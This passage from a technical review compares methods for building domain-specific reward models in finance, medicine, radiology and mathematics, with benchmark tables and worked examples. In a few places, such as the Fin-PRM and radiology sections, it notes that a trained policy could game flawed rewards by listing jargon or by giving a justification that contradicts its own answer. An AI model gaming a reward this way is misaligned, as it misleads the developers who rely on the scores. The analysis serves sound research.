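| Test | General reward model | Merged with MAmmoTH (mathematics) | Merged with MetaMath (mathematics) | Merged with a programming model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mathematics | 68.2% | 85.2% | 79.6% | 71.8% |
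| RewardBench, code | 78.9% | 84.1% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 47.6% | 44.7% | 44.5% | 45.6% |
| RewardBench, safety | 44.6% | 43.8% | 43.5% | 43.9% |
| Best-of-16, GSM8K | 35.3% | 40.5% | 40.7% | – |
| Best-of-16, MBPP | 17.2% | – | – | 17.2% |

Merging the general reward model with MAmmoTH raised its mathematics score by 17 points and lowered its hard chat score by about three. The general model was already below chance (50%) on hard chat and safety, so these results don't show how much performance a good reward model would lose from merging.

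Choosing among 16 programs did not improve. Lin and colleagues point out that even always choosing the best program would have solved few extra tasks. Their sampling settings probably contributed, because they generated the programs at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the samples nearly alike. They used 1.0 for mathematics.

The gains may not come from domain knowledge. Both mathematics models improved judgments of code, and MetaMath improved them slightly more than the programming model did. The specialist models may have contributed a general ability to follow step-by-step reasoning, which would help less with a question about drug interactions or tax law.

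The method also needs a few labelled pairs from the field to choose λ, so Lin and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning the reward model on those pairs would work as well as merging. Training on a small set of mathematics pairs raised accuracy on the same pairs from 84.4% to 90.2%, but RewardBench mathematics rose only from 68.2% to 68.7%, and the best-of-16 score did not improve. Training on code pairs also failed to carry over to RewardBench. However, the reported percentages suggest that the sets contained only about 32 and 84 pairs. The experiment shows that merging is a better use of a handful of labels, but fine-tuning on a few thousand expert pairs might still beat it. A harder test would compare merging with training the mathematics model on the general preference pairs, which would combine the same two sources of data without averaging weights.

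The result also held for Mistral models, where merging a reward model with a mathematics model raised the RewardBench mathematics score from 55.0% to 85.0%. The practical gain was much smaller, as the best-of-16 score on GSM8K rose only from 44.2% to 46.6%. Lin and colleagues also merged the LLaMA-2 reward model with a mathematics model and a programming model at once, and the merged model scored 85.2% on mathematics and 83.0% on code.

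Accuracy fell when λ was large, and Lin and colleagues recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5. At high values, the scoring layer receives its input from a network that has had little reward training. Merging also changed the size of the scores, and on code the gap between the scores of better and worse answers shrank steadily as λ rose. Smaller gaps could weaken the signal in PPO, but Lin and colleagues did no reinforcement learning.

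The tests covered only 7-billion-parameter models in mathematics and programming. These fields suit the method because the better answer is usually the correct one. In medicine, a merged model might detect an unsafe dose but still give it too little weight relative to a reassuring tone, because its scoring layer was trained on everyday preferences.

### A process reward model built on financial definitions

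After a merge, nobody can easily see which facts the reward model is using or correct a wrong one. In *Fin-PRM*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead wrote the facts down in a knowledge base. They used CFLUE, a set of Chinese multiple-choice finance questions with explanations by experts. A large language model, Qwen3-235B, extracted key terms and definitions from the explanations, such as the price-to-book ratio, which compares a company's market price with its book value. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote 3,000 step-by-step solutions, which they used to train a process reward model. Nobody ranked any answers for this purpose, but the method depends on explanations that experts had already written.

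Each step of a solution received three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Importance:** A smaller model continued the solution from that step eight times, and the score was the fraction of attempts that reached the right answer.
- **Quality:** Qwen3-235B judged how coherent and logical the step was.
- **Accuracy:** Half of this score depended on whether the step was a valid move towards the known answer, and half on whether its claims agreed with the knowledge base and the expert's explanation.

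The combined score is a weighted average in which each score s has a weight proportional to e^s, so higher scores count for more and the formula is lenient. Steps with a combined score above 0.5 are labelled good. Suppose a step scores 0.75 for importance and 0.9 for quality, and is a valid move but contradicts the knowledge base, so its accuracy score is 0.5. Its combined score is 0.74. If it had agreed with the knowledge base, the combined score would have been 0.89, so the step is labelled good either way. The fact check changes the label only when the other scores leave a step near the threshold.

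The label for a whole solution depends on

correct answer (1 or 0) + 1.5 × share of the relevant financial concepts used

and the solution counts as good if the total exceeds 1.25. Zhu and colleagues wanted to penalise right answers that draw on too little financial knowledge. But if a question has six relevant concepts, a right answer that uses one of them scores exactly 1.25 and counts as bad, while a wrong answer that uses all six scores 1.5 and counts as good. DeepSeek-R1 probably gave few wrong answers, so this may have affected little of the training data. Still, a policy trained on such a reward has a reason to list financial terms.

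Fin-PRM ranks solutions by adding its prediction for each whole solution to the average of that solution's step scores. Zhu and colleagues first used it to choose 1,000 solutions for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| How they chose the 1,000 solutions | Accuracy on CFLUE |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.3% |
| At random | 43.8% |
| Mathematics process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 56.5% |
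| Mathematics process reward model, 72 billion parameters | 57.1% |
| Fin-PRM | 58.2% |

Fin-PRM improved accuracy by 12.9 points, but a mathematics reward model of similar size, with no special training in finance, improved it by 11.2. Specialising in finance added only 1.7 points in this test.

The choice of reward model mattered more in best-of-N sampling. With 16 candidates, Fin-PRM beat majority voting, which picks the most common answer, by 5.1 points, while the smaller mathematics model did worse than majority voting. In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with Fin-PRM reached 70.5% on CFLUE, which Zhu and colleagues report as 3.3 points higher than rewarding correct answers alone. The policy trained with the mathematics reward model got worse late in the run.

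The knowledge base may contribute little to these margins. Zhu and colleagues found that weighting step and whole-solution scores equally worked best, but they did not retrain the model without the knowledge base. Fin-PRM was also trained on CFLUE's training questions and tested on its test questions, which gave it an advantage in format and subject over the mathematics models. The paper's main text lists Fin-PRM's base model as Qwen3-8B, which is newer than its rivals' base, but the appendix lists Qwen2.5-7B. Pan and colleagues describe such confounding as a general problem in research on rewards, because the choice of data, training algorithm and sampling method can all produce gains that look like the effect of a better reward.

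Another weakness is that a step can score well even if it describes a check against sources the model did not have. In a worked example from the paper, the question asks what to call bank business that earns fees without appearing on the balance sheet. One step of DeepSeek-R1's solution describes checking the definition against formal regulations, such as a country's banking law. The model's instructions contained only the question, so it could only have relied on memory, yet the step scored 0.686 and counted as good.

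### Checking medical reasoning against retrieved guidelines

Fin-PRM uses its knowledge base only to make training labels, so the finished reward model has to rely on what it learned from them. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) also gives its reward model documents each time it scores a solution. For each question, a search system retrieves 100 passages from each of four collections of clinical guidelines, textbooks, medical reference articles and material on rare diseases. It keeps the 32 most relevant passages and gives the reward model as much of their text as fits into 3,072 tokens.

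Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each step of a solution as sound or unsound, using the passages and the correct answer. This labelling cost about $20. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then learned to predict the labels from the question, the passages and the solution, without the correct answer. A solution's score is its lowest step score, so a solution with steps at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 scores 0.20.

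One test question concerned a pregnancy with too much amniotic fluid. The first four steps of one solution were sound, but the fifth gave a blockage in the baby's urethra as a possible cause. A retrieved passage explained that such a blockage leads to too little fluid, and Med-PRM's scores dropped sharply from that step onwards. A reward model without documents still gave the false step a fairly high score.

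Labels based on continuations, like Fin-PRM's importance score, are less reliable on hard medical questions because most continuations fail even when the step is sound. Yun and colleagues had two senior medical students label 180 steps from six questions, and a physician reviewed the labels. On the hard questions, Gemini's labels correlated at 0.71 with the human labels, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for two versions of the continuation method. The gap was much smaller on the easy questions, with correlations of 0.74 for Gemini and 0.64 and 0.70 for the two continuation versions.

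Yun and colleagues then used a Llama model to generate 64 solutions to each question and selected answers in several ways. The figures are averages over seven medical tests.

| How they selected the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 70.0% |
| Best-of-64, reward model trained on continuation labels | 69.0% |
| Best-of-64, Med-PRM | 72.4% |
| Majority vote weighted by Med-PRM's scores | 72.7% |

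Med-PRM improved on a simple majority vote by less than three points. Yun and colleagues also trained a version without retrieved documents, which still beat the reward models trained on continuation labels. Adding documents improved it further, so some of the gain came from better labels and some from the documents. The researchers seem to have added the documents to labelling and scoring at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward model needs them once it has good labels.

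Med-PRM did less well in another team's test. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a correct solution to each of 6,500 medical questions with a version containing planted errors, such as a missing safety check. Its main measure averages how well a model identifies wrong steps and correct ones. Med-PRM found 83.8% of the wrong steps but also flagged many correct ones, and it scored 56.1. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as a judge, scored 75.4. Med-PRM normally reads retrieved passages, so the result may understate its ability if the test left them out. False alarms do limited harm when a developer is ranking solutions, provided they are equally common in good and bad ones. They would matter more in training, where the policy would lose reward for correct steps.

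Medical knowledge made a difference in this test. The best mathematics process reward model scored 62.7, higher than Med-PRM, but only because it accepted most steps. It found just 31.7% of the wrong ones.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how much physician review helps when most of the labelling is automated. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on solutions with planted errors, once with the original labels and once after physicians had reviewed them. The review raised the overall score only from 84.8 to 86.5, but it raised the share of wrong steps that the model found from 70.1% to 76.7% and cut the share of fully correct solutions in which it wrongly flagged an error from 5.6% to 2.1%. The scores for both versions are inflated because the test errors came from the same process as the training errors.

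Even after the review, the model found only 53.4% of the errors in which a solution skipped a necessary earlier step and 68.8% of the missing safety checks, compared with 97.5% of wrong numbers. Retrieval would probably leave much of this gap, because a retrieved passage can contradict a false statement, but detecting an omission requires knowledge of what the solution should contain. Experts can supply that knowledge without ranking anything, for example by listing the checks that each kind of decision requires.

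### Rewarding agreement with radiologists' reasoning

The American College of Radiology publishes guidelines on when a scan is appropriate, with experts' ratings of each procedure and their written reasons. Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, turned about 1,800 of these recommendations, covering 30 conditions, into training and test questions. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had to choose between "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" and "usually not appropriate".

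The policy was trained with several combinations of evidence and reward. For each rating, F1 combines the share of the policy's predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. Macro F1 counts the three ratings equally, while weighted F1 gives common ratings more influence.

| Training | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the right rating | 33.5% | 37.1% |
| The same, with summaries of the guideline's cited studies in the prompt | 45.6% | 56.6% |
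| Also a reward for matching the experts' reasoning, scored by a language model | 52.7% | 65.6% |
| Also a reward for matching the experts' reasoning, scored by sentence similarity | 51.6% | 65.6% |

The policy received the study summaries, which did not change the reward. They added 12 points to macro F1 and more than 19 to weighted F1. Rewarding good reasoning added another six or seven points to macro F1 and nine to weighted F1. Evidence in the prompt therefore helped more than the improved reward, so a developer who can retrieve good evidence should probably give it to the policy as well as to the reward model. The starting point was also very weak. About 64% of the cases are "usually not appropriate", and always giving that rating would yield a weighted F1 of about 50%.

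The cheaper reasoning reward compares sentences by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning:

reward = c × average of the best match for each expert claim

where c is 1 if the rating is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the closest matches to two expert claims have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, a right answer earns 0.7 and a wrong one earns nothing. Similarity is a crude test because "MRI is needed" and "MRI is not needed" use almost the same words. Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge that both kinds of reasoning reward can miss logical errors. Requiring the right rating limits the harm, but a policy could still earn the full reward for a justification that contradicts its own conclusion.

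A program can avoid this problem if the guideline is precise enough. *Beyond Outcome Verification* uses fixed rules to check each step a policy takes when assessing the risk of bias in medical studies, a task with defined criteria and a set order of decisions. The reported F1 was 6.5% higher than when only the final answer was rewarded. But few clinical decisions follow such a strict procedure.

### Letting the reward model search

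In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model that chooses what to look up when comparing two long answers. It can search Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv or the medical database PubMed, read the results, and search again if necessary before picking the better answer.

Hu and colleagues trained a reward model on more than 27,000 answer pairs that no expert had labelled. To make each pair, a language model read a document, wrote a question about it, and answered the question once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counted as the better one. Reinforcement learning rewarded the reward model for picking the better answer, and gave it an extra reward for using a suitable search tool, but only if its final choice was right. The model searched far too much when they removed that condition, and searched too little and guessed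 when they removed the extra reward.

RM-R1, a general reward model with the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base, was also trained on the same pairs but without search. This makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of more data from the effect of search.

| Reward model | Wikipedia questions | Scientific questions | Medical questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
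| RM-R1, trained on the 27,000 pairs | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenReward, trained on the 27,000 pairs with search | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, no search | 70.0% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 76.4% | 58.6% | 53.4% | 62.8% |

The data added about 14 points, and search added another 23. Search helped GPT-4o much less, as it wasn't trained to use search for this task. A developer therefore can't expect the same benefit from attaching a search engine to an existing judge, although today's models are much better at using search tools than GPT-4o was.

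However, the test favours reward models that can search. Hu and colleagues built the test pairs the same way as the training pairs, so the answer labelled better is always the one written from a document, and the reward model can often search a similar collection. It may have learned to pick whichever answer resembles the search results. That is useful when the results are reliable, but it differs from judging which answer would help a patient or a researcher more.

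On other tests, the advantage was much smaller. OpenReward averaged 78.5% on RewardBench and PandaLM, another general test. RRM-7B, a reward model without search but with about 15 times as much training data, averaged 78.1%. Hu and colleagues also used OpenReward to choose preference pairs for training a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The policy's average on three knowledge tests rose from 45.9% to 48.0%, compared with 47.1% when RM-R1 chose the pairs. The score on TriviaQA, the test that depends most directly on recalling facts, did not improve. All three tests use short answers, so they may miss an improvement in the long, factual answers that OpenReward was built to judge.

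### When the source is wrong or out of date

A reward model that relies on a source will also reward the source's mistakes. This is a particular risk in medicine because clinical guidelines change continuously, as *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes. If a guideline lowers the recommended dose of a drug, a reward model that relies on the old version will penalise the policy for recommending the new dose. Reinforcement learning would then teach the policy to recommend the old one.

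The radiology study comes closest to measuring the effect of a weaker source. Tziakouri and Menolascina tested their policies on four conditions absent from the training data, first with the studies the guideline cites and then with studies their own system found on PubMed. With the retrieved studies, weighted F1 fell by between six and nine points, from 63.6% to 54.9% in the worst case. Macro F1 changed much less and rose slightly for one policy. The retrieved studies were real and on the right subject, so the loss came from less careful selection of evidence. Documents with false or outdated advice could do more damage.

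OpenReward's Wikipedia index dates from 2018, so the reward model will find no support there for correct statements about later events, and it may prefer answers that repeat what was true in 2018. Its high score on Wikipedia questions is weak evidence about this risk, because those questions were written from documents that contain the answers.

The methods differ in how easily a developer can correct an error. With Med-PRM or OpenReward, replacing a document takes effect at the next search, although the reward model may also have learned the old advice from its training labels. Correcting Fin-PRM's knowledge base has no effect until the developer relabels the solutions and retrains the model. A merged model is the hardest to correct because no one can identify the weights that hold an outdated fact. The developer has to find or train a newer specialist model and merge again, and the newer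 model must still share an ancestor with the reward model.

Developers can test a reward model for outdated knowledge before using it to train a policy. They could collect questions on which the official advice has changed and write two answers to each, one following the old advice and one following the new. A reward model with retrieval should prefer the new answer when it is given the current guideline. Repeating the test with only the old guideline would show how far the model follows whatever document it receives. Experts would need to confirm which advice is current, but checking a few dozen questions would take them far less time than labelling a preference dataset.

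## Is it better to train a reward model on one field or on many?

A developer with expert data from one field can train a reward model on that data alone or combine it with data from other fields. Combining usually works better, sometimes even in the field the developer cares about. Training on one field works better when fields require conflicting judgements, such as rewarding a full answer in one and a refusal in another. Even then, a developer can train specialists separately and distil them into one model that keeps most of their accuracy.

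### How far mathematical training carries over

Most process reward models, which score each step of a solution, were trained on mathematics. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models help in other fields. They took about 150 college-level multiple-choice questions from each of 14 fields and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write 16 solutions to each question. They compared a baseline majority vote with a vote that weighted each solution by the lowest score a reward model gave any of its steps. If six solutions scoring 0.3 give answer B and four scoring 0.8 give answer C, C wins the weighted vote by 3.2 to 1.8.

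| Field | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6% | +0.4 | +0.7 |

The better of the two mathematics models added 4.8 points in mathematics but only 0.7 across the other fields combined. Physics and chemistry gained more than 0.7 points, probably because many of their questions involve calculation. Each field has so few questions that a one-point gain represents one or two questions.

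Zeng and colleagues then made training data for all 14 fields. The same Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each of 5,750 new questions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model looked for the first wrong step in each. This gave about 84,000 labelled solutions after filtering. They used these to continue training a reward model that had already learned from mathematics, and the result, VersaPRM, beat the mathematics models in every field. In law it gained 7.9 points over majority voting, compared with 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. (The second figure is higher than in the table, probably because this comparison used more solutions per question.)

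VersaPRM improved even though many of its labels were wrong. The team checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the labelling model's verdicts that a solution was sound and 70% of its verdicts that a solution contained an error. They estimate that about 75% of the labels are right, compared with about 80% for PRM800K, a well-known mathematics dataset labelled by people. The labelling model needed the correct answer and written definitions of good and bad steps. Without them, agreement on the solutions it judged sound fell from 83% to 7%. The method therefore suits only questions with an answer key.

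Some newer reward models transfer better to other fields. *GPRM* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter process reward model developed mainly for mathematics. It scored 0.65 on a set of programming tasks, compared with 0.52 for an 8-billion-parameter general model from the Skywork family. On graduate-level science questions, the two scored almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.57. Skill at checking proofs may transfer more easily to checking programs than to checking answers that also require factual knowledge.

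### More data or more varied data?

VersaPRM learned from more examples as well as more fields, so its success alone doesn't show which mattered. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained one reward model on only the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all 14 fields. The mixed sample gave better results outside mathematics and slightly better results in mathematics too.

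This is good evidence for training on diverse fields, because both models were trained on the same number of solutions in the same format. But both also started from a reward model already trained on the mathematics in PRM800K, so more mathematics may have added little compared with the other fields. A mixture might not beat mathematics alone if the starting model had no mathematical training.

Training on varied data may also make a reward model better at following arguments in general. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports further training of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on planning problems, in which a solver has to find a valid sequence of actions. This substantially improved the model's results on tests outside mathematics, in a benchmark that includes biology, medicine and logic. Planning problems contain no medical facts, so the model probably improved because it got better at checking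 reasoning.

More data can't easily make up for a base model that lacks the facts. Zeng and colleagues also built VersaPRM on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and it did worse than the Llama version. They attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge. Early specialisation isn't always a handicap, though. Starting from a mathematics reward model built on Llama improved the results in mathematics and did no harm elsewhere.

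### Scalar and generative models on the same test

The effect of single-field training also depends on the kind of reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared scalar and generative models that score either whole solutions or individual steps. They built all four kinds on the same language models and trained them on solutions from the VersaPRM data.

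They then trained each kind on one field at a time and compared it with the version trained on all 14. Single-field training caused large drops in best-of-16 accuracy for the scalar models, and the drops were slightly larger for those that score whole solutions. Generative models lost only a little accuracy and improved in some fields. A developer with data from only one field therefore has a good reason to choose a generative model.

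This experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of the amount of data, because training on one field also meant using far fewer examples. Lee and colleagues think the amount explains much of the difference, since scalar models need a lot of training data. The equal-sized samples in the VersaPRM study show that diversity also matters, at least for scalar process reward models. Nobody ran the same test on generative ones.

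The generative models also learned to imitate a 32-billion-parameter language model's explanations of why solutions were right or wrong, whereas the scalar models were trained only on labels. Some of the generative models' advantage may therefore have come from the larger model's knowledge.

Among the models trained on all 14 fields, the generative outcome model did best overall and the generative process model did worst. The two scalar models performed about equally. The generative outcome model also beat both scalar models on medical and legal exams that were not part of its training. In mathematics, by contrast, scoring each step had helped the scalar models, and the generative process model had come close to the generative outcome model.

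### Why scoring every step can backfire

A process reward model has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution. Suppose it correctly accepts 97% of sound steps, its errors are independent, and it rejects a solution if it rejects any step. It then has an 86% chance of accepting a sound solution with five steps, but only a 54% chance with 20 steps. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that the expected squared error in the logarithm of a process reward model's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. The proof assumes a minimum error per step and a limit on how closely the errors are related. For outcome models, they prove an upper bound on the error that doesn't depend on the solution's length.

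Their measurements fit this account better for the generative process model than for the scalar one. Across the 14 fields, the generative model's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller where the average solution was longer (a correlation of −0.61). For the scalar model the correlation was only −0.06, so length explains little of its performance from field to field.

Long solutions also give a language model more chance to correct itself. In ProcessBench, a mathematics test with human labels for each step, 15.3% of the solutions reach the right answer despite an earlier wrong step. Process reward models did particularly badly on these solutions because they are trained to treat everything after the first error as wrong. Those built on a larger base model did worse, possibly because they learned this assumption more thoroughly.

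Wrong labels are another problem. A label for a whole solution is reliable if there is an answer key. Step labels in law or medicine usually come from a language model, which makes mistakes like those Zeng and colleagues found by hand. When Lee and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the scalar process model's accuracy fell sharply, while the generative model was less affected.

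The problem for the generative process model was instead that long solutions were rare in its training set but common in the final evaluation. The training set included a written explanation only if its verdict matched the step labels up to the first error, and long solutions often failed this test. Lee and colleagues tried better labels and a less strict filter, but neither brought the training lengths much closer to the evaluation lengths or improved the results. The mismatch is a plausible cause of the poor performance, but they haven't shown that removing it would help.

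Generative models are much slower than scalar ones. On the same hardware, a scalar model took 0.0005 seconds per solution, the generative process model 0.0306 and the generative outcome model 0.0571. Scoring a million solutions would take about eight minutes with a scalar model and 16 hours with the generative outcome model. This is partly because the generative models wrote ten explanations for each solution and averaged the verdicts. A developer could have them write fewer, but would probably lose some accuracy.

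### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, isolated the effect of model type more cleanly by training a scalar and a generative model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same general preference pairs. The generative model named the better answer without first writing an explanation, so it had no extra help from a larger model. The GRAM method adds an earlier stage in which the model learns to write pairs of answers to a prompt without being told which is better.

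| Test | Scalar | Generative | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the training source | 69.3% | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| RewardBench | 74.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| HHH-Alignment (helpful, honest and harmless answers) | 76.0% | 80.3% | 85.4% |

The scalar model did better on familiar data and the generative model did better on unfamiliar data. A 3-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. A scalar model may therefore be the better choice for a narrow, stable task, such as scoring one kind of report, but it is riskier for a field where the questions keep changing. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports a similar result for value models, which predict a policy's future reward during training. The generative version's advantage grew as the problems became less like the training data.

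However, better judgement of unfamiliar answers may not bring an equal gain in training. According to *RRC* (2026), generative reward models rank answers much better than scalar ones trained on the same pairs, but are only slightly better as a source of scores for reinforcement learning. One reason is that a generative model, after writing out its reasoning, often puts nearly all its probability on one verdict, so its probabilities no longer reflect how much better one answer is.

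Wang and colleagues also measured how many labels a new task needs after general training. When they fine-tuned GRAM on 3,000 pairs of summaries labelled with people's preferences, it reached 75.6%, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on all 92,000 pairs. General training can therefore replace most of a field's labels, at least for a task as common for language models as summarisation.

Unlabelled text from the field helped too. In another experiment, all the models were trained on the same 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, but their earlier training differed. Accuracy was 56.5% with no earlier stage, 67.4% with 100,000 general answer pairs that excluded summaries, 71.6% when the general pairs included some summaries, and 74.7% when all 100,000 pairs were summaries. Using more relevant pairs therefore raised accuracy by about seven points without increasing the number of pairs.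 The narrowest data worked best here, unlike in the VersaPRM experiment, but the test also covered only summaries. A hospital with few expert labels but many unlabelled answers to clinical questions could use the same approach.

### Learning general preferences first

A developer can train a reward model first on general preferences and then on preferences from one field. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested this order on four simulated fields. ChatGPT answered each of 13,000 questions four times, as a researcher, a corporate manager, a talk-show host and a poet. For the business reward model, the manager's answer counted as better than the other three, and the other fields worked the same way.

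Reward models built on LLaMA and trained only on the field's pairs averaged 77.9%. Training them first on about 90,000 general pairs, judged by people for helpfulness and harmlessness, raised the average to 83.1%. Adding two more general datasets to the first stage brought no further gain (82.2%). General preference data therefore helped the models learn what a particular audience likes, even though it contained nothing specific to the four fields.

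The second stage also made the models worse at judging general preferences. Cheng and colleagues found two ways to limit the loss. One was to use the larger and more varied general data in the first stage, at a small cost in field accuracy. The other was to keep some language-model training during the second stage:

total loss = ranking loss + μ × imitation loss

The imitation loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word of the preferred answer. With μ at 1, the reward model kept more of its general ability but lost a good deal of field accuracy. With μ at 0.1, it still kept much of its general ability, and its field accuracy barely changed, averaging 82.9%.

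The four fields are a weak stand-in for professional judgement, because the reward models mostly had to recognise whether an answer sounded like a poet or a manager, which requires little knowledge of literature or business. Still, the data illustrate a case where one reward model for all fields must fail. For the same question, the business labels rank the manager's answer above the poet's, and the literary labels reverse that order. A scalar model trained on both labels equally often, with no information about the audience, minimises its loss by giving the two answers the same score. More data won't help, so the developer has to train separate models or include the intended audience in the prompt.

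### When fields interfere with each other

Fields can interfere with one another even when their labels don't directly conflict. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained generative reward models on 74,000 preference pairs from mathematics, code and safety, adding the fields one at a time and testing each version on RewardBench.

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
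| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Mathematics training lowered safety accuracy by three points, and adding the other two fields then lowered mathematics accuracy by almost four. Code accuracy improved at every stage, including the stage that used only mathematics. This fits the transfer seen in other studies, since judging proofs and programs both involve looking for errors. In safety, the reward model has to decide whether the policy should answer at all, and a refusal may be better than a correct, detailed answer.

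Su and colleagues explain the interference through the gradients, which give the direction in which each field would change the model's weights. With only mathematics and safety, one small training step changes the mathematics loss by approximately

−η ( a‖g_m‖² + b g_m·g_s )

where g_m and g_s are the two gradients, a and b are the fields' weights in training, and η is the step size. The last term is negative when the fields pull in conflicting directions. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and ‖g_m‖² is 1. If g_m·g_s is −0.4, the mathematics loss falls by 0.3η, when mathematics on its own would have lowered it by 0.5η. If g_m·g_s is −1.2, the mathematics loss rises by 0.1η, so the step makes the model worse at mathematics.

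The reward made the problem worse because it depended only on whether the final verdict was right, so training gave little guidance on how to judge each field.

To avoid these problems, Su and colleagues trained a specialist model for each field and then distilled all three into a new model. The new model writes a judgement, and training compares the probability it gave each token with the probability given by the specialist for that field. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the new model gives it 0.3, the signal is log(0.6/0.3), or +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.1 and the new model gives it 0.4, the signal is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely.

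The results below are for reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They are averages over the fields that each benchmark covers, and each specialist model was tested only on its own field.

| Benchmark | Before training | Three specialists | One model, joint training | One model, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 65.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| RewardBench | 77.2% | 92.0% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
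| RewardBench 2 | 54.8% | 73.8% | 61.6% | 69.1% |
| JudgeBench | 57.9% | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.3% |

The specialists beat the jointly trained model on every benchmark, and joint training brought no gain on JudgeBench. The distilled model recovered most of the difference. Its largest remaining gap was on the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, where it scored 54.1% and the specialist scored 62.8%. With a different base model, the distilled model scored slightly higher than the specialists on average across 12 tests.

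Distillation had some advantages besides the separation of fields. It required three extra training runs, and the specialists could read written criteria for their field while guiding the new model, which added 1.7 points to average accuracy. Judgements about mathematics were so long that they made up 63% of the training text. Without a correction for this imbalance, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 points on safety. Some apparent interference between fields may therefore come from giving one field too much weight.

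Outside the three training fields, the results were mixed. The distilled model beat the jointly trained one by 5.3 points when choosing the best of several pieces of creative writing, but trailed it by 2.8 points when comparing pieces in pairs.

### Can one model learn different ways of judging?

Joint training can work well if the training data show the model how to judge answers to each kind of task. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two styles of reasoning by training 8-billion-parameter generative models on examples of each. Broad reasoning considers many qualities of an answer, while deep reasoning first works out a solution and then checks the answers against it.

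A model trained on ordinary reasoning was 68.2% accurate on matters of preference and 72.2% on matters of correctness. Training on the broad style instead raised accuracy on preference to 69.3% but lowered it on correctness to 70.2%, while the deep style lowered preference to 65.9% and raised correctness to 72.8%. A model trained on broad examples for preference and deep examples for correctness scored 70.0% and 73.5%, higher than either style alone. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks then raised these scores to 72.6% and 78.7%. The reward again depended only on the final verdict, so such a reward doesn't always prevent a model from learning several fields together, though the earlier examples had already taught this model two distinct ways of judging.

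Judging answers by the wrong standard can sharply lower accuracy. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes written instructions for judging answers in a particular field. These transferred fairly well between similar tests, such as two sets of chat prompts, but in one case mismatched instructions lowered accuracy by 14 points compared with using none. A developer who combines fields therefore also needs a reliable way to tell which field a prompt belongs to.

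Training on several fields can likewise help a policy or interfere with it. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a policy trained on several fields did better than a mathematics specialist on 16 of 30 competition problems and worse on 11. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found mathematics and science more susceptible to interference than logic and puzzles. But training a policy for several fields doesn't necessarily require several reward models. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that a policy trained on mathematics and chat with one general reward model kept its gains in mathematics and most of the gains in chat.

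### Borrowing labels from an easier field

Sometimes a developer has no labels in the target field but plenty in a related one. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that uses labelled pairs from the related field, called the source, and unlabelled answers from the target. One part of the model learns to identify which field an answer comes from, using the model's internal representation of that answer. Training changes the representation to make this difficult, while a second part learns preferences from the source labels. If good answers in both fields end up with similar representations, the preferences carry over to the target.

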